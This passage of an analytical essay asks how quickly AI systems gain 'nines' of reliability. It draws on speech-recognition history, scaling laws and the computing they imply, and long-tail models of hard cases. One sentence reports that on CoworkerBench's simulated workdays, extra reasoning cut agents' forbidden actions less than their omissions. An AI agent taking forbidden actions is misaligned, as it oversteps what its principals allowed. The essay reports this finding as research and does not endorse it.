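By 2021, a large share of the errors on Switchboard came from the scoring. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) described IBM's new record as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues had a linguist check the reference transcripts against the recordings. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but none from machines.

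Most of the corrections involved contractions. When a speaker said "I'm", a program had always changed it to "I am" in the reference transcript, which distorted the count of right and wrong words. Correcting the transcripts cut the error rate of IBM's system from 4.4% to 2.7%. Accepting alternative forms of words and leaving out hesitations and sounds such as "uh-huh" lowered it to 2.3%.

IBM's system gained 0.28 nines without any change to its output. Most of that gain came from removing mistakes in the test, and the rest came partly from making the test easier. Under the same final scoring, the best of the paid human transcription services had an error rate of 4.3%, so IBM's system was clearly ahead of professional transcribers on this test.

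The 2000 test had other weaknesses after two decades of use. Researchers had tuned their systems on it and trained them on recordings of most of its speakers, so a further small gain could have come from familiarity with the test.

### The errors outside the tests

*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial systems on 50 real call-centre conversations. The systems got between 16.5% and 19.2% of words wrong, while the best research systems at the time got about 5% wrong on Switchboard. Calls about travel bookings were among the hardest, probably because they contained many dates, places, prices and company names.

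Different test conditions explain part of the gap. Research systems usually received recordings already cut into stretches of speech, while the commercial systems had to find the speech in whole calls. Research systems could also learn the style and vocabulary of the test from similar training data. On Switchboard, the three commercial systems had error rates between 10.2% and 11.6%. Faria and colleagues later found that correcting the reference transcripts and scoring roughly halved the error rates of several commercial systems on that test, so some of the errors counted in the call-centre study may also have come from faulty transcripts or scoring. Others cannot check this because Szymański and colleagues could not publish the calls or name the systems.

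*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) found that error rates also differed by speakers' race. The study tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a large gap.

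The table compares results from around 2020.

| Speech | Word error rate | Nines per word |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean, best research system | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Switchboard, best research system | 4.9% | 1.3 |
| Switchboard, three commercial systems | 10.2% to 11.6% | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Call-centre conversations, the same three systems | 16.5% to 19.2% | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Interviews with white speakers, average of five systems | 19% | 0.7 |
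| Dinner parties, best research system | 30.5% | 0.5 |
| Interviews with Black speakers, average of five systems | 35% | 0.5 |

The average error rates understate how differently the systems served the two groups of speakers. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is useless, the systems failed on 23% of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6% of the clips of white speakers. By that measure, their reliability was 0.6 nines for Black speakers and 1.8 nines for white speakers.

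Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems were worse at recognising the sounds of Black speakers' speech. The systems' vocabularies covered at least 98% of the words in both groups' interviews, and the gap in error rates was just as large when Black and white speakers used identical phrases. Error rates were higher for speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, where interviewees used few of these features, the systems did about as well as they did for white speakers in California. Koenecke and colleagues recommended more varied training data. Adding more recordings of the dialect could therefore remove many errors at once.

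### Moore's extrapolation to zero errors

In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Roger Moore (2003) estimated how much training speech a system would need to stop making errors. He used earlier experiments on broadcast news, in which each tenfold increase in training speech lowered the error rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In one experiment, increasing the training speech from 8 to 140 hours lowered the error rate from 26.4% to 21.0%.

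Extending these lines to zero errors gave 600,000 to 800,000 hours of training speech for one set of experiments and 3 to 10 million for another. Moore estimated that a person hears about 150,000 hours of speech by the age of 80. With 10,000 hours, as much as a ten-year-old has heard, a machine would still have an error rate of 10% to 20%. Moore concluded that the field needed methods that learned more from the same data.

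Moore was right that new methods were needed. IBM's 2017 system learned from only about 2,000 hours of telephone speech and had an error rate of 5.5% on Switchboard and 7.7% on the 2004 test. Telephone conversation is harder to recognise than broadcast news, so neural networks had clearly lowered the error rate achievable with a given amount of training data.

Speech recognition has also reached the amounts of training data that Moore thought fantastic, but it still makes errors. In 2025, UZH News reported on a comparison with human listeners in which the best system had learned from more than 500 years of continuous speech. That is about 4.4 million hours, within Moore's higher range. The system, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, still gets 7.4% of words wrong on a mix of short English recordings.

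The error rate could not keep falling by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in data, because it would reach zero. At the rate in Moore's first example, each tenfold increase removes about 4.3 points. One increase would take a system from 8.6% to 4.3%, a gain of 0.3 nines, and the next would take it to zero, an infinite number of nines.

### Hannun's forecast for 2030

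Hannun, a speech researcher, expected papers that merely improve the word error rate on a benchmark to gradually disappear by 2030, possibly much sooner. Switchboard and LibriSpeech had both saturated when Hannun made the forecast, and further gains on them no longer made much practical difference. The forecast is half right so far. Progress on LibriSpeech's clean test has almost stopped, but developers now compete to lower word error rates on harder recordings.

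The best-known contest is now the Open ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which *Position* (2026) describes as a response to the saturation of tests on short English recordings. The March 2026 update to the results in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranked 86 systems by word error rate, and the top two were only 0.05 points apart.

Hannun also predicted that machines would do 99% of transcription by 2030, with people checking the results and handling the hardest recordings. Accuracy on clear speech makes this plausible for captions and lectures, but medicine looks further off. *Decoding disparities*, a December 2024 study, tested four systems on conversations between patients and nurses in home care and found that the best had an average error rate of 59%. Half of that system's transcripts had error rates below 39%, so some very bad ones raised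 the average. The scoring also counted correct words as errors when the system assigned them to the wrong speaker.

A third forecast, that systems would adapt to individual users, follows from Hannun's view of the remaining errors. Short clips often don't contain enough information to determine what someone said, so a system needs context, as a human listener does. In one experiment Hannun cites, giving a system the user's contact list raised the share of names it recognised from 2.4% to 73.5%.

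Faria and colleagues provide some support for this view. They took an ordinary system with an error rate of about 6% and kept up to 10,000 candidate transcripts for each phrase. If someone who knew the answer had picked the best candidate every time, the error rate would have been 0.18%. The right words were nearly always among the candidates, but the system often did not choose them.

### Speech recognition in 2026

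The best system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026, made by the company Cohere, had an average error rate of 5.42% on eight sets of short English recordings, including meetings, earnings calls, speeches and audiobooks. Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in November 2023, had 7.44%. Errors on these recordings have been halving about every five years if Whisper was the best system of its time, or more slowly if a better one already existed.

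Systems still make more errors on longer recordings. The best system's error rate averaged 7.32%, and Whisper large-v3's averaged 11.2%. One of the four collections in this test, CORAAL, supplied the interviews with Black speakers in Koenecke and colleagues' study. Given its 7.32% average, the best system's error rate on CORAAL would be below 30% even if it made no errors on the other three collections, and it is probably much lower. In 2020, the commercial systems averaged 35% on clips from CORAAL. The comparison is loose because the leaderboard uses whole interviews and its own scoring rules, but it suggests that systems have since stopped making at least some of the errors Koenecke and colleagues found.

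Results on noisy speech depend on the test. Organisator's *Automatic speech recognition makes great progress* reports that Whisper large-v3 beat human listeners in almost every condition and matched them in pub noise in the comparison that UZH News covered. But Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* rates modern systems from normal to mildly impaired by human standards.

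Speech recognition systems still get some small but important words wrong. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review of clinical studies, systems from Google and Amazon failed on sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" more than 90% of the time. Leaving these sounds out lowered the error rate on Switchboard, but in a clinic they can be a patient's answer to a yes-or-no question.

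### Comparing speech recognition with AI agents

Progress in speech recognition is a poor guide to the pace of AI agents. Even when it was fastest, error rates on most tests took about three years to halve, which is roughly ten years per nine. METR's curve implies 15 to 20 months per nine for agents.

The history of speech recognition is useful as a warning about extrapolation. A forecast made in 2004 from the previous decade's trend would have missed the coming plateau, and one made in 2011 from the plateau would have missed the fastest progress on record. AI agents could also gain nines of reliability at a steady pace for years and then stall until researchers find a better method.

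Comparing easy and hard tests can help explain a slowdown. If agents stop improving on one benchmark but keep improving on harder tasks of the same kind, as speech systems did when progress on LibriSpeech stalled, the benchmark probably has too few useful questions left to measure further progress. If they stop improving on both, the method may have reached a limit.

AI agents, like speech recognition systems, probably do worse in ordinary use than on tests. In 2020, a commercial speech recognition system was about half a nine less reliable on real calls than the best system was on the Switchboard test. OpenAI's figures show a similar problem for agents on research tasks. A system can also fail far more often for one group of users than its average suggests, so an employer needs to test an agent on the employer's own work and customers.

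Human disagreement should limit agents less on tasks with a definite outcome. Two transcribers may never agree on whether a caller said "was" or "is", but an airline can check whether an agent refunded the right ticket. Reports, designs and research plans are more like transcripts, because competent reviewers disagree about them. When missing context makes an instruction ambiguous, an agent can also ask what the user meant, which most speech recognisers could not do.

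## How much computing does each additional nine cost?

Speech recognition improved as researchers found better methods and trained systems on more data with more computing. Researchers have also fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a language model's errors to the computing used to train it. According to these formulas, each tenfold cut in errors requires increasing computing by the same factor. If computing also grows by a constant factor each year, each nine takes as long as the last.

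How much more computing each additional nine takes depends on the kind of error. The multiple is enormous for errors in predicting text, the kind scaling laws usually describe. It seems much smaller for failed tasks. At the pace METR's curve implies, each nine takes roughly 30 to 90 times as much computing as the last, if better algorithms count as extra computing.

### Loss and the failure rate

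In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, which is 1.6 for a probability of 20% and 0.1 for 90%. The model's loss on a text, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all its tokens.

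OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed loss as a common measure of progress and published OpenAI's figures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

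If loss were a failure rate, its fall from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years would be a gain of only 0.11 nines. Yet the 50% time horizon rose from between 2 and 15 minutes for many GPT-4-era models to about a working week for recent ones.

A model can also have a high loss without making any mistakes, while a task fails only if the result is wrong. If two words would fit a sentence equally well, the best a model can do is give each a 50% probability, and its loss is then 0.69 whichever one the writer chose.

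### The cost of a tenfold cut

The usual scaling law is

L = E + A/C^α.

L is the loss, C is the computing used in training, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The exponent, α, sets how quickly extra computing reduces the loss. E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains no matter how much computing is used, because text is partly unpredictable.

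Hestness and colleagues showed in 2017 that errors fell as a power law in the amount of training data for several kinds of neural network, including those for translation and speech. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted power laws to the loss of language models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included an irreducible term in their formula for loss, in work usually called Chinchilla, after their model.

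Now suppose that the failure rate on a fixed set of tasks also follows a power law in computing, with no floor. Cutting it tenfold requires C^α to grow tenfold, so

computing per nine = 10^(1/α).

That is 100 times as much computing if α is 0.5, about 2,150 times if α is 0.3, and ten billion times if α is 0.1. These multiples look prohibitive, and they would be if companies had a fixed amount of computing. But while computing grows g-fold a year, the failure rate falls as a steady exponential, proportional to g^(−αt) after t years. With k = 10^(1/α), the earlier formula for years per nine, log(k)/log(g), becomes

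years per nine = 1/(α × log₁₀ g).

### Growth in computing and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If α is 0.5, that growth alone would add a nine every 2.9 years.

Better algorithms and training data help too, by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that this requirement falls several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing some statistical assumptions could move certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

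One experiment points to a lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

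Results from small models may not carry over to large ones, and the error could go either way. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports that the savings from new algorithms between 2012 and 2023 grew as models got larger. Savings that grow with scale raise the exponent α, so every later nine needs less computing. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.35 would cut the increase in computing per nine from 2,150-fold to about 720-fold.

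The table assumes that better algorithms and data are worth a threefold increase in computing each year, a figure between these estimates. Multiplying this by the fivefold growth in actual computing gives 15-fold growth in effective computing a year.

| Exponent α | Effective computing per nine | Years per nine, computing alone (5-fold a year) | Years per nine with better algorithms (15-fold) | Years per nine if growth in computing halves to 2.5-fold (7.5-fold) |
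|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 4.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 14.3 | 8.5 | 11.4 |

The time each nine takes depends far more on the exponent than on the growth rate. Halving the growth in computing lengthens that time by only about a third, because the formula uses the logarithm of growth.

### How long the growth can last

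Money is the most obvious limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. If a training run costs $1 billion today and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the run that adds the next nine would cost about $8 billion with α at 0.5, and $35 billion with α at 0.3. With α at 0.1, it would cost about $42 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. A low exponent therefore slows progress to the next nine and makes it likely that growth in spending will end before that nine arrives.

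Growth in training computing may also slow before then because part of it has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends companies will reach that limit around 2027. If everything else continued, growth in computing would fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

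Chip production is a tighter constraint. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the computing power used for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that leading companies have outpaced production by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They may have a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more directly on production. Production would have to accelerate to sustain the current pace, though AI companies and their suppliers already invest nearly $1 trillion a year.

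Slower exponential growth would still give evenly spaced nines, only further apart. Linear growth would be much worse. If companies added the same amount of computing each year and algorithms stopped improving, the failure rate would follow a power law in elapsed time. With α at 0.5, each nine would require 100 times as much total time since the start as the one before. Steady improvement in algorithms would prevent this. If they tripled in efficiency each year while computing stayed constant, each nine would take about 4.2 years at the same α, provided that researchers could keep finding such improvements without more computing for their experiments.

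### The case that exponents are too low

Two papers have used scaling laws to argue that deep learning is close to its practical limits. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), by Thompson and colleagues, concluded that computing needs would soon constrain many applications and, if trends continued, put important benchmark milestones out of reach. Since then, the computing used for leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold, so the limit was further away than the paper suggested. Thompson and colleagues also predicted that the cost of computing would push researchers towards methods that need less of it, which fits the later gains from algorithms and data.

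In 2025, Coveney and Succi argued that the scaling exponents of language models are so small that further scaling cannot make the models highly reliable. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) restate the argument in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* and put typical exponents between 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources, which they call unsustainable. They compare this with standard numerical methods in physics, where halving the error often takes only 1.4 times the resources. They also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4 divided by the number of independent dimensions in the data, which would put it below 0.1 for any data with more than 40 dimensions.

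Critics replied that developers do not try to bring the loss to zero. Succi and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but say the exponent still determines how efficiently extra resources reduce the loss.

Another reply is that the exponents are low because they were estimated without E, the irreducible loss. The Chinchilla formula includes E and has an exponent of about 1/3. Succi and colleagues answer that including E makes the outlook worse at large scale, because the part of the loss that can still fall becomes a small share of the total. With an exponent of 1/3, an irreducible loss equal to 1% of the starting loss makes up most of the remaining loss once the dataset or model grows beyond about a million times its starting size.

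Loss also falls more slowly with computing than the exponent of 1/3 suggests, because that exponent applies to model size and data separately, and training computing is roughly proportional to their product. If model size and data grow by the same factor, the reducible part of the loss falls only as C^(−1/6), where C is training computing, so a tenfold cut takes a million times the computing.

The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't establish that high reliability is out of reach. A 1,024-fold increase in effective computing takes about two and a half years at 15-fold growth a year, so whether it is "unsustainable" depends on how long that growth lasts. More importantly, Succi and colleagues' conclusion concerns total loss, which has a floor because some wording is unpredictable. The failure rate on tasks doesn't have the same floor, because users don't need a model to predict every word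 a stranger will write.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets out a theory in which every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size or design. Such limits would keep models from gaining more nines only if they were low. GPT-6.2 Astra may already have about three nines on simple prompts about arithmetic and symbols, so any limit on those tasks is probably at least that high.

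### Why tasks improve faster than loss

One reason a small fall in loss can matter is that part of the loss is irreducible. The irreducible loss for OpenAI's data is not public, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 0.60. The later fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 cut the total by 16%, but it would have cut the reducible part by about half, from 0.31 to 0.16. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. On the same assumption, reaching 0.68 would halve the reducible part again.

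Loss is also an average over all tokens, while success at a task may depend on a few of them. In a program, for example, one token in a thousand might be a choice between a right and a wrong function. If a model always picks the more likely option, it goes from failing to succeeding when its probability for the right function rises from 45% to 55%. The loss on that token falls by 0.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002. Small gains at each step also multiply over a long task.

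The same thresholds make task success hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examined multiple-choice tests, where a model's accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives to the right answer and to each wrong answer offered. Scaling laws predict overall loss well, but they are little help in predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

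The observed pace gives an estimate of α, the exponent for tasks. If effective computing grows 15-fold a year, it grows 30- to 90-fold per nine at METR's pace of 15 to 20 months per nine, which implies an α of 0.5 to 0.7. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, α is between 0.35 and 0.5. All of these values are several times the exponents that Succi and colleagues give for loss. But Mertens and colleagues' estimate of 7 to 9 years per nine on office tasks implies an α of only about 0.1. At that exponent, the growth in computing would probably end before the first full nine was complete.

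These figures are calculated as if all progress came from computing and more efficient training, so they are not true scaling exponents. METR's pace is also an extrapolation from success rates well below 99%.

### Reinforcement learning

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

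OpenAI's loss figures show the same thing over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. A forecaster who used pretraining loss alone would have expected reliability to stall.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much of the improvement in open-weight models, which anyone can download, came from sources other than pretraining. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If reliability followed the index and pretraining stopped improving, each nine would take about twice as long. Ivanov thinks the figure may not apply to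 the leading companies' closed models.

Reinforcement learning may also have sped up progress temporarily. While it uses a small share of a company's computing, the amount it uses can grow much faster than the total. Suppose it starts at 1% of the total and grows 25-fold a year while total computing grows fivefold. Its share reaches 25% after two years, and its growth must soon slow to fivefold a year. If failures fell as a power law in this computing, each additional nine would then take twice as long, because log 25 is twice log 5. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown for this reason, but it had not appeared by November.

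### Computing spent on each answer

A model can also use more computing when it answers, by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gain from this either, since OpenAI says that reasoning step by step does not reduce that loss.

Repeated attempts also follow power laws. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses an experiment by Brown and colleagues, who gave models many independent attempts at mathematics and coding problems. The negative logarithm of the share of problems solved at least once fell as a power law in the number of attempts. When that share is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the failure rate, so each additional nine again multiplies the number of attempts needed by a constant. With an exponent of 0.5, that constant would be 100. These nines are useful only if something can pick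 out the correct attempt.

A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every user, but it pays for extra attempts on every task. Spending 100 times as much on each answer may make sense for a mathematical proof or a drug design, but not for processing an airline refund.

### Pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026

METR analysed OpenAI's loss figures two days after their release. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) plots the loss of 13 models by date, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

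We can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how large this change is. With an exponent of 0.1 and no irreducible loss, effective computing would have grown about 1.3-fold a year before the break and 6.5-fold after it. With an exponent of 0.05, it would have grown 1.6-fold a year before and about 40-fold after. Both rates from before the break are far below the fivefold annual growth in computing that Epoch AI reports for leading models, and counting better algorithms would widen the gap.

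That suggests OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace since February cannot last, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. Pachocki is more optimistic and thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027.

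The break could also be partly an artefact, a possibility that Mowshowitz says Toby Ord raised. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, which may have affected the scores.

Other measures of ability show no matching acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, which could explain why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes stayed on theirs. The indexes measure success on tasks, so they are better evidence than loss of the time per nine, and they show no sign that it has become seven times shorter.

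## Does a long tail of hard cases slow the later nines?

The usual reason for expecting later nines to take longer is that extra computing does least to fix the failures that remain, so it adds fewer nines. On this view, agents master the common cases first and then face a long tail of many rare kinds of case, which together make up a large share of the remaining failures.

The arithmetic behind the argument is sound, since a mixture of fast- and slow-improving tasks can make one nine take a year or two and the next ones ten years each. But this happens only if the hard tasks also improve more slowly than the rest, and there is better evidence of that across different kinds of work than within a single benchmark.

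### Two speeds of improvement

The argument has three premises:

1. Failures come from different kinds of case, and developers fix some kinds faster than others.
2. The kinds they fix fastest disappear first, so slow kinds make up a growing share of the remaining failures.
3. The slow kinds stay slow.

It follows that the overall failure rate falls more and more slowly. Suppose an agent fails half of all its tasks at the start. On 90% of tasks, its failure rate halves every six months, and on the other 10% it halves every three years. After t years, the overall failure rate is

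f = 0.45 × 2^(−2t) + 0.05 × 2^(−t/3).

| Years | Failure rate | Share of failures from slow tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 15% | 26% |
| 1.4 | 10% | 36% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 78% |
| 7 | 1% | over 99% |
| 17 | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

The agent reaches its first nine after 1.4 years. The second nine takes another 5.6 years, and each later nine takes 10 years. Someone who extrapolated from the first year would expect 99% reliability after 3.3 years, less than half the 7 years it actually takes.

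Researchers have estimated similar speeds. A failure rate that halves every six months falls tenfold in 20 months, the upper end of the range that METR's curve implies. Halving every three years is a little slower than Mertens and colleagues found on office tasks.

### A continuous spread of speeds

If tasks improve at only two speeds, each additional nine again takes as long as the last once the slow tasks cause most of the remaining failures. The slowdown continues only if there are always some kinds of case that improve more slowly than the ones developers have just fixed.

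Suppose the failure rate on each kind of case falls as e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of improvement for that kind. If the speeds follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, the average failure rate is

f = f₀ × (1 + θt)^(−k).

Here f₀ is the starting failure rate, θ sets the scale of the speeds, and k sets how many of them are close to zero. When k is small, many kinds of case barely improve. The failure rate for each kind falls exponentially, but the average failure rate falls as a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) proves this result for errors that shrink at different speeds as a neural network trains.

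The table compares the two-speed example with a gamma distribution in which k is 2 and θ is 0.88 per year. Both start at a 50% failure rate.

| Success rate | Two speeds | Gamma distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 99% | 7 years | 7 years |
| 99.9% | 17 years | 24 years |
| 99.99% | 27 years | 79 years |

An observer could not easily tell the two apart before 99%, but they give very different dates for the fourth nine.

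The gamma distribution is mainly a mathematical convenience. Shima, Takada and colleagues found that the failure rates of software faults don't always follow it, and that in one project a model without this assumption better predicted how many faults testers would find. The number of speeds near zero matters more. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows this for repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average over all problems falls as a power law, because a few problems have a tiny chance of success on each attempt.

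In an older example from software testing, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, analysed a command and control program whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew 11.7-fold, but the estimated time between failures grew only 3.7-fold, a gain of 0.56 nines. At that rate, total testing time would have to grow about 80-fold to gain a full nine. They explain that frequent faults show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find and each matter less. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

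### Rare cases and learning

AI systems learn from examples, so they may also master common cases first. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a very simple learner that memorises the right response to every situation it meets and fails in every new one. If there are m equally common situations, its failure rate after n examples is about e^(−n/m). In real data, a few situations are often very common and a great many are rare. If the frequency of the i-th most common situation is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), then

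failure rate ∝ n^(−a/(1+a)).

Each nine takes 100 times as many examples as the last when a = 1, and 100 billion times as many when a = 0.1.

If the number of situations is finite, the learner eventually meets even the rarest ones, and its failure rate then falls exponentially. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, but thinks it captures a real reason why errors follow power laws. The model's most obvious weakness is that the learner can't apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one.

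In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues considered skills rather than situations. They proposed that a network learns the most frequently used skills first, and tested this on 500 small puzzles, some much more common in the training data than others. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but their average error across the puzzles fell smoothly as a power law.

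Real language models fit the theory less well. On most words, prediction improved gradually over several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by the skill they seemed to need. The group sizes fell off roughly as the theory predicts, though with a wide margin of error. Michaud's team considers its riskiest assumption to be that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces. A later paper, *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast errors fall with further training.

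Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner loses accuracy by ignoring cases it has seen only once. Some of these cases will hardly ever recur, but others belong to uncommon kinds that are still worth learning, and the learner can't tell the two apart from a single example. In one calculation, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of case, and about 17% of the examples are each the only one of its kind. A learner that failed to memorise these would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

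Feldman also cites image classifiers trained with a privacy method that limits memorisation. Their error rate was 2.0% instead of 0.8% on handwritten digits, and 17.3% instead of 7.2% on house numbers. Each is a loss of about 0.4 nines, though some of that loss may come from other effects of the method.

### Examples and calendar time

These theories relate errors to the number of examples, which need not grow by the same amount every year. As with computing, each nine takes as long as the last if the number of relevant examples grows by the same factor every year. A long tail can therefore explain why scaling laws are power laws without making later nines take longer.

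Later nines take longer if examples of rare cases accumulate at a constant rate, as they might for a fleet of test cars that never grows. The self-driving safety researcher Koopman (2018) compares two hypothetical fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles and drive a billion test miles. The first fleet's surprises come from 100 kinds, each of which appears about ten times, so engineers can fix them all. The second fleet's come from 100,000 kinds, of which only about 1% appear during testing. Fixing those raises the distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles, a gain of 0.004 nines.

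Developers can also look for rare cases instead of waiting for them. Novikov notes that errors can fall exponentially with the number of examples if developers choose each one to remove a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. This requires strong assumptions, including that developers can tell where the system is still uncertain.

### Hard tasks that improve as fast as easy ones

A long tail of hard cases slows the later nines only if the agent improves more slowly on those cases, not if it merely starts out worse at them. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy and 10% are hard, and an agent starts out failing half of the easy ones and 99% of the hard ones. If its odds of failure halve every six months on both, it reaches 90% reliability after 2.5 years, 99% after 5.0 and 99.9% after 6.7. The third nine takes less time than the second because by then the agent already succeeds at most of the hard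 tasks.

METR's shared-slope curve assumes that the odds of failure fall by the same factor on every task. It predicted hidden results better than METR's standard curve, which is some evidence against the long-tail argument on METR's tasks. But the comparison didn't include a curve that lets tasks improve at different speeds. METR lists a change of this kind among those it had not been able to try.

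Reliability improves at different speeds for different kinds of work, as the estimates for software and office tasks show. The speed can also vary within a single job. On the simulated working days in CoworkerBench, additional reasoning reduced omissions much more than it reduced forbidden actions. An agent whose job combines fast- and slow-improving work could gain its first nine quickly, but gaining the second would then depend on the slow-improving work.

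### Slips on easy tasks

Some failures seem unrelated to hard cases. METR found that agents occasionally fail very short tasks that should be easy. If these failures are random slips, the long-tail argument doesn't apply to them, because a more careful model would make fewer slips on every kind of task.

A task that is easy for people can still be a hard case for a particular model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems that differed only in their numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few sets of numbers, and sampling each problem more times made this pattern clearer by filtering out random errors. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on the simple prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* were similarly concentrated.

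Slips probably matter more on long tasks, where one can lead to another. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent always, never or sometimes completes, and attributes the mixed results to chance. When one step departed from the usual route to a solution, the next was 23 percentage points more likely to do so. Chance probably also explains some, but not all, of the mixed results on CoworkerBench.

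The remaining failures on short tasks therefore seem to be mostly hard cases for the model, while those on long tasks are a mixture of hard cases and slips. If a model fails a task that takes a person a few seconds, that is weak evidence of a slip unless the model usually succeeds when it tries again.

### Fixing many cases at once

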